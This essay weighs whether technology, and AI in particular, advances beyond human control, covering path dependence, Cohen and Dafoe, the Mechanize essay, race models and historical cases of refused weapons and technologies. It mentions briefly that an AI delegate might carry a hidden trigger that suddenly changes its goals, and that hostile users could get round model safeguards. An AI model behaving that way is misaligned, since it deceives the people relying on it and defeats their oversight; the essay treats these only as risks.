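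In this version the two colours usually end up sharing the urn. But if popularity attracts customers more than proportionally, one colour takes over. For example, if the odds depend on the squares of the numbers, two reds and one white give red a 4/5 chance, and three reds and one white give it 9/10. The chance of three reds in a row rises to 36 per cent, and there is a 54 per cent chance that the first colour drawn will win every later draw.

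The urn shows that a market could lock itself into an inferior technology by accident. It doesn't show how often this happens, and the most famous example is disputed. In 1985 the economist Paul David argued that the QWERTY keyboard was such an accident. Its designers had arranged the letters in the 1870s partly to stop the typebars from jamming. Typists then learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought the machines because typists knew how to use them. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, and David cited US Navy experiments in which the gains from retraining typists on it covered the cost within ten days of full-time work.

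Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the Navy study was badly designed and that Dvorak had probably been involved in it. A government study in 1956 had found no case for switching, and later research suggested that Dvorak's layout was at most a few per cent faster. Liebowitz and Margolis also pointed out that QWERTY had beaten many other keyboards in an open market.

Liebowitz and Margolis seem to have the stronger argument about efficiency, but their evidence does not show that QWERTY had to win. If several layouts are about equally good, efficiency can't explain why the world settled on this one, and an early accident becomes a more plausible explanation. They did show that such accidents may reduce efficiency only slightly. Whether accident or efficiency decided the outcome, the choice was between keyboards. An urn with two colours in it represents only that kind of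 choice, so it can't show that people might have gone without typewriters.

### Bicycles and power stations

Economists who study path dependence tend to treat early events as chance, while sociologists look for the groups behind them. In 1984 Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker published the study that made the bicycle the constructivists' favourite example. They began by asking which groups cared about the bicycle and what each thought was wrong with it. On the high-wheeled model, the pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a bigger wheel meant more speed. Athletic young men liked the speed and the danger, but women and older men considered it unsafe, and it was almost impossible to ride in a long skirt.

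The air-filled tyre, which John Dunlop introduced in 1888, shows how such a disagreement could end. Dunlop wanted to reduce vibration, which bothered riders of the low-wheeled models. Racing cyclists did not mind vibration, and they thought the tyres looked ridiculous until riders who used them began to win races. After that, both groups wanted the tyre, for different reasons. Pinch and Bijker call this "closure", and they stress that the tyre succeeded as a way to go faster, which was not the problem Dunlop had set out to solve.

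The study is convincing about how social groups decide which problems matter, but it gives too little weight to why some solutions worked. Air tyres were faster whatever anyone thought of them, and the chain drive made a huge wheel unnecessary by letting a small one turn several times for each turn of the pedals. If high-wheelers had stayed popular for another thirty years, people would probably still have discovered that a low bicycle with gears could keep up with them.

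Thomas Hughes's idea of momentum helps explain when such choices become hard to reverse. In *Networks of Power* (1983), he compared how electricity supply developed in Chicago, Berlin and London. Engineers in all three cities knew about the same generators and transformers. Chicago ended up with one dominant company and large power stations. London, where local authorities guarded their independence, had dozens of small suppliers using ten different frequencies before the First World War. Once thousands of motors and lamps depended on a particular frequency, changing it became expensive, but Britain did it anyway. Parliament created a national grid in 1926, and the new grid authority paid to convert areas that used other frequencies.

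In an earlier study, Hughes traced momentum to people as well as equipment. The German firm BASF had learned to make ammonia at very high pressure. After the First World War it needed work for its engineers and factories, so it used the same methods to make methanol and then petrol from coal. The petrol could not compete with cheap oil, and in 1933 IG Farben, which BASF had joined, accepted a price guarantee from the Nazi government. The firm had a large investment to protect and each step made the next more attractive, but the chemistry did not make the agreement inevitable.

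### How much has to be inevitable

Whether technology follows a fixed path depends on how specifically the path is described. Broad capabilities such as farming, electric light or powered flight may be close to inevitable in societies that have the prerequisites and many people who want them, but the particular designs are not. Dates can vary by months or by more than a thousand years, and the order is fixed only where one invention requires another.

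The argument that humans will lose control of technology requires only that some capability will arrive whatever people decide and that people cannot control it in any form, not that inventions come in a fixed order or at fixed dates. The evidence from multiple invention supports the first claim for capabilities that many people are already pursuing. It gives little support to the second, because whether people can correct a machine often depends on its design. Nuclear power may have been bound to come once physicists understood fission, but people could still choose among reactor designs. In the type that exploded at Chernobyl, the chain reaction could speed up as the cooling water boiled away, while in most other power reactors it slows down.

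This helps only if people choose the safer design before momentum builds, and the Collingridge dilemma makes that hard. Variation in dates could also help, because a delay of even ten years gives institutions more time to respond. A determinist could object that the controllable designs might be slower or more expensive, so rivals would choose less controllable ones, but that objection depends on competition rather than on a fixed order of invention.

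Heilbroner did not think his sequence put technology beyond control. He called determinism a problem of a particular period, when technical change had broken loose but the means of guiding it were "still rudimentary". He wrote that it would remain a problem until the public had far more control over technology than it had in 1967. He evidently believed that people could gain that control without changing the order of inventions.

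## Whether competition removes the choice to refuse a technology

A society may prefer a slower or safer technology even if its rivals do not. Writers who defend something like the autonomy thesis have proposed two mechanisms that could keep technology advancing despite that preference. One is that people everywhere want more productive power and eventually get it. The other is that groups that refuse a powerful technology lose out to groups that adopt it.

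### Cohen's argument from scarcity

The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978) that productive power grows because of human nature. Roberts, in *Analytical Marxism*, calls the book arguably the most accomplished defence of technological determinism.

Cohen distinguished a society's *productive forces*, such as its tools, skills and technical knowledge, from its *relations of production*, which settle who controls them. Each limits the other. Slavery could not be the general condition of workers in a society that runs on computers, he thought, because people educated enough to operate the computers would revolt and win. But by the same reasoning, a society that keeps its workers as slaves cannot run on computers. To show that technology explains the social order more than the reverse, Cohen needed a reason for technology to keep advancing. He found it in three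 facts about people:

- *Scarcity*: they have to work to satisfy most of their wants.
- *Intelligence*: they can think of ways to improve their situation.
- *Rationality*: once they know how to satisfy a pressing want, they tend to do it.

People also rarely go back to worse methods, so improvements accumulate. Sooner or later the existing social order gets in the way of further growth, and Cohen thought people would then replace it with the order best suited to growth. Chibber (2011), in *What Is Living and What Is Dead in the Marxist Theory*, explains that on this view history would take much the same course if it started again from the same point.

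Cohen also argued that a revolution in a society too poor for socialism would end in a return to capitalism. Thirteen years later the Soviet Union collapsed, and Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022) follows Cohen in presenting this as a dramatic confirmation of the theory. But this is only one case, and competition might also explain the collapse, because the Soviet Union was in an expensive arms race with a richer rival.

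Cohen wrote that the future, so far as it is inevitable, is inevitable "because of what men, being rational, are bound to do", so he was not a fatalist. His argument therefore threatens human control less than it first appears to. If technology advances because people want it to, they are getting what they want, and under his argument a society that cares more about safety could still refuse a particular machine.

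### Wanting growth and being able to bring it about

Levine and Wright (1980), in *Rationality and Class Struggle*, objected that a class may have an interest in growth without being able to bring it about. To change a society, a class needs organisation, ideas and material resources, which it may not have when it needs them. Technical progress can even make it harder for a class to act. Better communications help workers to organise, but together with better transport they also let employers spread production across several countries, which makes workers easier to divide.

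Levine and Wright's best example is feudal Europe. They suggest that most peasants would have preferred a society with no lords and no technical progress to one with slow progress and lords who took the surplus, but the peasants were too weak to bring that society about. The lords were fighting each other for territory and needed revenue for soldiers and equipment, so they had a reason to want better farming. On this account, rivalry between lords drove technical progress, and a universal wish to escape scarcity had little to do with it.

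They also cite the traditional Marxist account of imperial China, in which merchants joined the ruling class, peasants lived in scattered communities, and nobody could replace the rulers. Production could therefore stagnate indefinitely. That account probably exaggerates China's stagnation, but the logical point doesn't depend on how much China stagnated. A society can keep an arrangement that holds back technology if nobody in it can change the arrangement.

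Later writers tried to defend Cohen's theory by weakening it. In one weaker version, a new social order only has to allow growth to continue, even if another order would promote it better. Several orders may then be possible and, as Chibber argues, class struggle decides which one people get, so this version gives up most of the theory's determinism.

Levine and Wright's objection succeeds against Cohen, but it shouldn't reassure anyone who hopes to control technology. If medieval peasants could not get the society they wanted, a modern public may also be unable to refuse a technology it doesn't want.

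### Dafoe on competition between groups

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe built a general theory on rivalry like that between the feudal lords, and called it *military–economic adaptationism*. Critics of determinism had argued that technology only opens a door. Dafoe, who now works at Google DeepMind, gave his answer in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation: military and economic competition "forces us through". The mechanism has four steps:

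1. A new technology appears, and each group is free to ignore it.
2. One group adopts it and becomes richer or stronger.
3. That group conquers some of the others, or takes resources from them.
4. The rest copy the technology, often before anyone attacks them.

The last step explains how competition could matter in peacetime. Dafoe compares it to a wind tunnel, which lets engineers discover a bad wing without crashing a plane. Governments can likewise imagine losing a war and reform before one starts. But this makes the theory harder to test, because a government may invoke a foreign threat to justify something it wanted anyway. Dafoe accepts that a critic could attribute the same behaviour to an ideology of capitalism or military greatness.

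Dafoe noticed that scholars who study short periods closely tend to find choice, while those who study long periods tend to find necessity. He thinks both can be right. Suppose a society that refuses a weapon has a 10 per cent chance, in each generation, of meeting a rival who uses that weapon to defeat it. A historian who studies one generation will probably see a free choice that worked. Over twenty generations, the society has only about a 12 per cent chance of avoiding defeat. Dafoe's main case is Japan, which gave up firearms for about two centuries until American steamships arrived in 1853.

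This condition of scale explains the disagreement well, but it limits what a determinist can claim. Twenty generations is about five hundred years, and most people who want to refuse a technology would be very satisfied with fifty. The calculation also assumes that some rival always has the weapon. If every group gave it up, the yearly danger would fall and the long-run result would change.

The long-run trends Dafoe points to, such as steady improvements in the speed of transport, the height of buildings and the density of transistors, are not strong evidence for competition in particular, because Cohen's mechanism would also produce them. Cases in which a rival forced a change are better evidence, though they vary in quality. Dafoe says Britain kept its small local electricity systems until the Second World War, when their cost became excessive, but the national grid dates from 1926, in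 peacetime. Under economic pressure of this kind, a country can keep paying more for something it values, at least up to a point.

The theory also risks being circular. If the only sign that a technology gives an advantage is that everyone adopted it, no evidence could prove the theory wrong. It needs some independent measure of advantage, such as the range of a gun or the cost of a ton of steel. It also explains little about technologies that give nobody power over anyone else. Dafoe himself thinks that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, although claims about national security still influence governments.

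### The Mechanize essay

Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, published the boldest recent version of the argument in October 2025. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but these only delay its arrival. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

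1. People discover technologies and do not choose them.
2. Societies can give up a technology only if they have a substitute that works about as well and costs little more.
3. AI has no such substitute, because it could in principle do any task.
4. AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that assists them.
5. So AI that replaces workers will come, whatever anyone decides.

Nobody chooses what physics allows, so in a sense people discover technologies. But a discovery does not determine what people build with it. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the technologies that separate civilisations invented independently, yet Mesoamericans had wheeled figurines and no carts. They also estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. This shows how fast a company can build something it wants, but not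 what happens when people try to prevent it.

The argument depends mostly on the rule about substitutes. Barnett and colleagues argue that countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal and gas, but that many built nuclear weapons because nothing could replace them. Human cloning doesn't fit the rule, since it has no substitute and nobody has developed it. They reply that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage. This is reasonable, but it narrows the rule to technologies that have no substitute and also bring large advantages quickly. Few past technologies meet both conditions, so there are few cases to test it on.

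Some of their other examples involve countries trying to monopolize a technology rather than refuse it. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century to keep the machines for itself, but the ban failed because other countries wanted them too. Its failure is weak evidence about whether rivals who all fear a technology could agree to do without it.

The claim that AI has no substitute is also doubtful. Human workers are a substitute for any AI that does a human job, and AI tools that help those workers are a closer one. Barnett and colleagues therefore need their fourth premise, that full automation would be so much more productive that neither substitute could compete with it.

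They defend that premise with the example of cleaning a room. A person with a vacuum cleaner cleans faster but still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. The example is convincing for jobs in which the person is only a cost. It is weaker where customers or courts want somebody to answer for a decision, because removing the person then removes part of what the customer is paying for. A government could also require a person to take part, and the rule would bind every company in the country equally, but foreign competitors could still automate fully.

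The weakest part of Barnett and colleagues' argument is its conclusion that any nation that refuses AI will fall far behind the rest of the world. This assumes that the rest of the world adopts AI. If the main rivals all refrained, none of them would fall behind the others, so the argument also needs the premise that rivals can't agree to refrain and keep to that agreement. Barnett and colleagues also concede that societies may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, so even on their view people could keep a good deal of control.

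### A race between two countries

A simple game shows why agreements not to develop a dangerous technology are hard to keep. Two countries each decide whether to develop it, and the table gives the payoffs, with country A's first.

| | B refrains | B develops |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A develops** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B refrains, A gets 4 by developing and 3 by refraining. If B develops, A gets 1 by developing and 0 by refraining. Whatever B does, A does better by developing, and the same is true for B. So both develop and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had refrained. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

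This looks ideal for a determinist, because two rational countries produce an outcome that neither wants. But the outcome follows from the payoffs, and countries can change those. Suppose they agree to refrain and let inspectors in. The inspectors catch a cheat with probability p, and the cheat then pays a penalty F. Cheating is now worth 4 − pF on average, while keeping the agreement is worth 3. Neither country gains by cheating if

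pF > 1

The penalty has to exceed 2 if the inspectors catch half of all cheats, and 10 if they catch one in ten.

Joint refusal is then stable, but it may not be the only stable outcome. If the penalty applies only to a country that cheats while the other complies, a country that expects its rival to develop the technology will develop it too, since 1 is better than 0. The countries therefore need to trust each other's intentions as well as the inspectors.

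The value of developing alone also matters. If it were 100, pF would have to exceed 97. Barnett and colleagues are therefore partly right, because an agreement needs more enforcement when the technology brings a greater advantage.

However, a very powerful technology may also endanger the country that builds it. Suppose that if either or both countries develop it, there is a 10 per cent chance of an accident that lowers both countries' payoffs by 20. This takes an average of 2 off every payoff except the one for joint refusal. Developing alone is now worth 2, less than the 3 from joint refusal, so neither country wants to be the only one to develop. They would race only out of distrust, because a country that expects the other to develop the technology gets −1 by joining in and −2 by refusing.

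Facing the same choice repeatedly can also help countries refuse a technology. A country that cheats gains 1 now but loses 2 in every later round if its rival retaliates by developing from then on. With these payoffs, the threat of retaliation is enough to deter cheating if the chance of another round is always more than one in three. Repetition helps least with a technology that would let the winner dominate everyone else, because there would be no later rounds in which to retaliate.

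### How rivals' numbers and knowledge change the danger

In the game above, countries choose only whether to develop the technology. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build powerful AI in which every team takes part and chooses only how careful to be.

Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

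If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, the risk of disaster with n teams is

1 − μ/(en)

or zero if μ is at least en. The formulas for better-informed teams are longer. With μ at 2 and enmity at 1, all three give these risks:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

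Extra rivals make this race more dangerous because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, and each team wins less often when there are more of them. Knowing how the teams compare also adds danger, because a team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it takes risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut corners to stay ahead.

Both results have exceptions. When skill matters much more, with μ at 10, and teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent. This is because only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. When enmity and μ are both low, it can also be safer for teams to know everybody's capability than only their own.

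The model can't show that a race is inevitable, because its teams have no option of staying out. In the model, the danger depends heavily on the enmity between rivals. If enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, the risk for five uninformed teams falls from 60 to 20 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging teams.

Inspections can support an agreement to refrain by letting each side see what the other is doing, but in this model teams are less careful when they can see how close a rival is. Inspectors could try to report only whether a country has broken the rules, not how capable it is, though this may be hard because evidence of one is often evidence of the other. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can undermine trust.

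### Whether rivals can learn to coordinate

In a reply to the Mechanize essay, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit argues that the essay treats humanity's present inability to act together as permanent. He agrees that humanity is not very coordinated now, but he sees a trend towards more deliberate action and argues that a civilisation capable of it could choose which technologies to pursue. He expects a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who build technology that makes human labour worthless.

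In the two-country game, Kulveit's point means that p and F can rise. Better monitoring makes cheating easier to detect, and stronger institutions make penalties more credible. AI might help. Dafoe suggested to 80,000 Hours that two sides could let AI delegates negotiate in a sealed environment that outputs only a deal or a failure to agree, so neither side has to reveal its secrets. But he also said rivals might distrust such delegates because, for example, a hidden trigger could make an AI suddenly change its goals.

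Kulveit's reply refutes the claim that nothing can stop full automation, because that claim requires coordination to fail in every future. But the reply doesn't show that coordination will succeed. Kulveit doesn't measure the trend, and if the ability to cooperate takes a century to develop, it won't help in a race that lasts ten years.

Competition therefore creates pressure to adopt a technology, and that pressure can be very strong. It removes the choice to refuse only if the technology gives its users a decisive advantage, somebody is determined to build it, and the others can neither deter that party nor protect themselves. These conditions may hold for some technologies and not others, and people can change at least the last one. Dafoe, who helped explain this pressure, does not think it determines what happens with AI. He calls global coordination almost a necessary and sufficient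 condition for a good outcome, because a coordinated world could limit AI deployment to what was safe.

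## Technologies that were refused, delayed or steered

If people cannot refuse a useful technology, history should contain no clear case in which they did. An unbuilt machine is not enough to settle the matter, though. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that the world leaves most possible machines unbuilt, often because nobody would gain from them. A fair test of *restraint*, in which a society does without a technology that it could have and has some reason to want, needs three conditions:

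- The technology was feasible, or people could have made it so with a reasonable effort.
- Somebody who could have built it had a strong reason to want it.
- They held back because of a decision, and not because it cost too much.

The last condition is hard to check because decisions change costs. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, American safety oversight has raised the cost of building a nuclear power plant about tenfold. If a company now rejects a reactor as too expensive, an earlier political decision is part of the reason.

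### Nuclear, biological and laser weapons

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. *Paths Untaken* (Matthijs Maas, Verfassungsblog, 2022) reports that states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. As far as anyone knows, only ten countries have ever built their own nuclear weapons, and one of them, South Africa, later dismantled its six.

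Sweden is among the cases that pass the test well, because it had capable physicists, a serious programme and no formal ally, but still gave up on nuclear weapons and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. West Germany and South Korea are weaker cases, because an American promise of protection let them give up owning the weapon without giving up its benefit.

None of the major powers gave up its own bombs. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States offered to hand atomic energy over to an international authority and to scrap its bombs once controls were working. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews studies that describe these years as a brief period when leaders seriously discussed avoiding an arms race. It also reports that one group of researchers has drawn the lesson for AI that rivals will not think a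 plan fair if it locks in one country's lead. Restraint has worked much better at limiting the number of nuclear states than at persuading the strongest ones to disarm.

Biological weapons are a more revealing case, because the United States gave them up and the Soviet Union only pretended to. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and in 1972 both countries signed a treaty banning the weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. The treaty provided for no inspections, so the chance of catching a cheat in the two-country game described earlier was close to zero.

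The Soviet breach supports the determinist, since a treaty that nobody can check did not stop a determined state. The American case is harder for the determinist to explain, because the United States did without the weapon for about twenty years while its main rival produced it in bulk, and it did not lose the Cold War. The United States could do without it partly because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

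States banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely. By 1995 a Chinese company was advertising a laser that could damage eyes from a few kilometres away, and the American army was preparing to buy one of its own. That October the Pentagon cancelled its programme, and states adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently. The ban has largely held. The weapon was feasible and states decided against it, but the reason to want it was never very strong. Armies have plenty of other ways to disable a soldier, and the protocol allows lasers that dazzle temporarily or that blind people only as a side effect.

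### Cloning, gene splicing and supersonic flight

Scottish researchers produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, the only lamb from 277 attempts. Others made cloned human embryos for stem cells in 2013, and a Chinese team announced two cloned monkeys in 2018. Cloning a person is therefore probably feasible, although many pregnancies would fail and some of the children might be ill. Nobody is known to have done it. Many countries forbid it, but the United Nations' 2005 declaration against it is non-binding.

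Barnett and colleagues argue that cloning would pay off too slowly to matter, and they reasonably add that it has been feasible for only about one human generation, too short a time to judge by. Grace's list of neglected technologies includes cloning and human genetic modification, which she thinks could make a country more competitive. Yet countries barely pursue either, even without an explicit agreement to hold back. The Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies in China. Norms can evidently hold in a country that competes hard in other technologies, at least when the benefits are distant and the harm to a child would be immediate.

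Recombinant DNA research, in which biologists join genes from different organisms, meets all three conditions, but the biologists wanted only a delay. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments until they understood the risks. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules, but ruled out the most dangerous experiments. The American government issued guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years. By 1978 researchers had made human insulin in bacteria.

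Researchers kept to the pause even though the experiments could bring them fame and, before long, money. Few laboratories could do the work, their researchers knew each other and most labs depended on public grants, all of which probably helped. The pause also lasted less than a year for most experiments, so nobody had to give up much.

Supersonic airliners are a weak example of a refused technology, because they were also a poor business. The US Congress stopped funding a supersonic airliner in 1971, and in 1973 regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise. Concorde, which the British and French governments had paid to develop, carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but it burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet, and airlines bought very few. The ban made the business worse by closing most overland routes, and no one can say with confidence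 whether the aircraft would have spread without it. In 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban, which may provide better evidence of whether supersonic airliners can spread when they are allowed to fly over land.

### Bans that failed

Barnett and colleagues list three failed attempts at restraint. In the first, Catholic monarchies tried to limit the printing press in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries but did not stop the growth of Protestantism. These rulers mostly wanted to control what people printed, and they used presses themselves. Francis I of France banned printing altogether in January 1535, but he backed down within weeks. The Ottoman Empire is a harder case for determinists because its first press for books in Turkish opened in the 1720s, more than 250 years after Gutenberg's. Historians disagree about whether the sultans had forbidden printing or too few readers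 wanted it.

Britain banned the export of machinery, starting with textile equipment in the 1770s, and kept the ban until 1843. It also forbade skilled workers to emigrate, but Samuel Slater left in 1789 disguised as a farm labourer. He had memorised how the cotton-spinning machines worked, and he helped to build a mill in Rhode Island.

In the 1990s, the American government tried to restrict strong encryption by treating it as a munition, which limited its export. Phil Zimmermann had released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries. Prosecutors investigated him for three years but never charged him. The government also promoted the Clipper chip, which would have let officials decrypt phone calls, but hardly anybody bought it. In 2000, the government dropped most of the export limits.

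Like Britain, the United States was trying to keep a technology to itself, not to give it up. Both failed to contain technologies that were easy to copy and carry. Slater had memorised how to build the machinery, and PGP fitted on a floppy disk. A bomb programme needs uranium or plutonium and large plants to produce it, which inspectors and spy satellites have some chance of finding. How easily a technology can be copied without detection probably explains more about whether a ban lasts than how badly people wanted the technology.

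### What studies of restraint have found

AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, looked for what it calls resisted technological temptations. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines these as cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology, but held back over harms that would have fallen on others. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching earlier writing, and then picked promising ones to study. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough values for the three that they investigated:

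| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (cooling the planet deliberately) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Political decisions, local protests and memorable accidents |
| Vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives, for COVID-19 | Ethics boards |

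The researchers looked for successes, so their cases can't show how often restraint succeeds, much as a list of multiple inventions can't show how common those are. They can show which conditions the successes had in common. Rick Korzekwa summarised them for AI Impacts in 2023:

- Social norms are powerful, especially when they back rules that somebody enforces. A drug company that had infected volunteers in defiance of the regulator would have risked its whole business.
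- Scientists have the most influence early on. After a journal editor broke the taboo on geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years.
- Regulators take the blame for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good, so they lean towards refusal.
- People go on citing accidents and scandals such as Fukushima for decades.
- A technology that people rarely use improves slowly, which gives them less reason to use it later.

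Korzekwa's biggest doubt is about who had an incentive to pursue these technologies. Cheaper energy and cleaner air would benefit a whole country, but no single company could have collected most of that value, so the trillions in the table overstate the incentive for any one decision-maker. The same doubt applies to Grace's longer list, which includes vaccines for strep A. American regulators blocked human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, and the people with most to gain from them had no say. Strep A killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide during that period.

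Maas searched more broadly, including technologies that people delayed or dropped for any reason. He later counted about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed proper investigation. In one of the odder cases, English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. In another, Edward Teller planned a bomb some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Other cases may not involve restraint. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to drivers who thought petrol engines more masculine, but heavy batteries and short range would also explain it.

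Maas counters that any list of abandoned technologies is probably too short. People remember the weapons that states built, while abandoned plans get little mention or stay secret. People may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. He is right about the bias, but nobody can say how many cases it hides.

He finds that states and companies gave up technologies most easily when development would be long and uncertain and yield nothing profitable along the way, when a single institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the idea. AI has these features weakly or not at all. Companies sell each model while they build the next, and several of them compete. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 research agenda, similarly notes that past cases often involved modest short-term benefits, whereas AI is likely to be extremely useful well before the point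 at which its authors think progress must stop.

### Steering instead of refusing

A society can also change which technology people adopt by making a better one cheap. Unlike refusal, this requires nobody to give anything up, so it is usually easier.

Solar power is the best example of a technology that was steered. Solar panels cost roughly $100 a watt in the mid-1970s, in 2019 prices, and less than 40 cents by 2019. The price fell by about 20 per cent each time the total number of panels ever made doubled. At that rate, making the total about a thousand times larger, which takes ten doublings, cuts the price by 89 per cent. But somebody has to buy the early panels while they are still poor value. Satellite builders bought some of the first. Japan began to subsidise rooftop panels in 1994, Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity from 2000, and Chinese manufacturers expanded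 to meet the demand.

In October 2025, Luke Drago, co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, answered the Mechanize essay in *Technocalvinism*, using renewable energy as an example. He notes that Barnett and colleagues accept that societies can give up a technology that has a good substitute. Fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time, and governments and investors set out to create one. If people can create substitutes, the rule about substitutes does not put technology beyond their control, and they can use it to decide where to spend money.

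This is a strong reply, but it has two limits. The first is that a good alternative does not by itself remove what it was meant to replace. The world still burned a record amount of coal in 2024, after solar power had become cheap. The second is that alternatives can take a long time to develop. Solar power took about forty years to become cheap, and Drago accepts that there may be less time to do the same for AI that assists workers. Once AI has replaced many workers, they will have less money to spend on tools that would keep them competitive.

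### Whether the determinist rule can fail

Drago also objects that no evidence could count against the rule, and Dafoe's theory may have the same problem. If people hold back a technology that seemed to offer quick, overwhelming advantages, a determinist can always conclude that its advantages were not overwhelming.

The objection is fair to the rule as it stands, though less so to its authors' treatment of cloning. They gave a reason for thinking cloning unimportant, its slow payoff, that does not depend on whether anyone has done it. What they did not do is say in advance how large or how quick an advantage has to be. A version that could fail would fix the terms before anyone knows the outcome, for instance:

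1. At least two rival states could build the technology within ten years.
2. Independent experts expect it to raise a country's output or military strength by at least a tenth within ten years of adoption.
3. Nothing else does the same job for less than twice the cost.

Under this rule, within thirty years at least one state would be using each technology that met the conditions, openly or in secret, whatever treaties other states had signed. The exact numbers matter less than choosing them beforehand. One technology that met the conditions and stayed unused for thirty years would refute the rule.

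Barnett and colleagues' conclusion about AI requires a stronger prediction, that once one state adopts such a technology, its rivals have to follow or decline. Biological weapons fit the weaker prediction that some state will build them, because the Soviet Union did. They fit the stronger one badly, because the United States neither followed nor declined, though a determinist could say that nuclear weapons were a substitute. Kennedy's warning was also a prediction by someone who thought the pressure to acquire the bomb would be hard to resist, and it turned out wrong. But neither case clearly meets all the conditions of the determinist rule, and few past technologies do. History supports the rule less than its proponents suggest, but has not refuted it.

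### The attempts to slow AI in 2026

Governments and companies tried several kinds of restraint on AI in 2026. The most abrupt was on 12 June, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company could comply only by disabling both models for all customers. The government feared that hostile users could get round the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method it had seen for doing this exposed only minor flaws, which other companies' models could also find.

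Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department regularly sends companies private letters requiring them to get a licence for certain exports, such as chip-making equipment to China. Using such a letter to shut foreigners out of an AI model everywhere was unprecedented. An official told Congress in a hearing that the department had not consulted other agencies first (S&P Global, 2026).

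The controls lasted less than three weeks. In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again, and on 1 July both models were available again. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic said it would give federal authorities its future models to test before release. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes how OpenAI had meanwhile agreed, under government pressure, to release GPT-5.6 at first only to users whom officials had vetted. An executive order earlier in June had disclaimed any mandatory licensing, but the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the resulting framework voluntary "in name only".

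A government can therefore take a leading AI model away from its users within hours, using a law it already has. Anyone who thinks AI companies are already beyond the reach of the state has to account for this power to delay. But the order was far from a refusal of the technology, because it only restricted who could use two finished models and did not stop Anthropic or anyone else from building better ones. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable models remained available elsewhere. The government also had no wish to refuse the technology, because it wanted American companies to stay ahead of China.

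The AI companies' leaders came closer to asking for restraint. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reports that they asked the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an immediate slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Amodei did not propose stopping. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) quotes him as writing that "progress will still seem fast".

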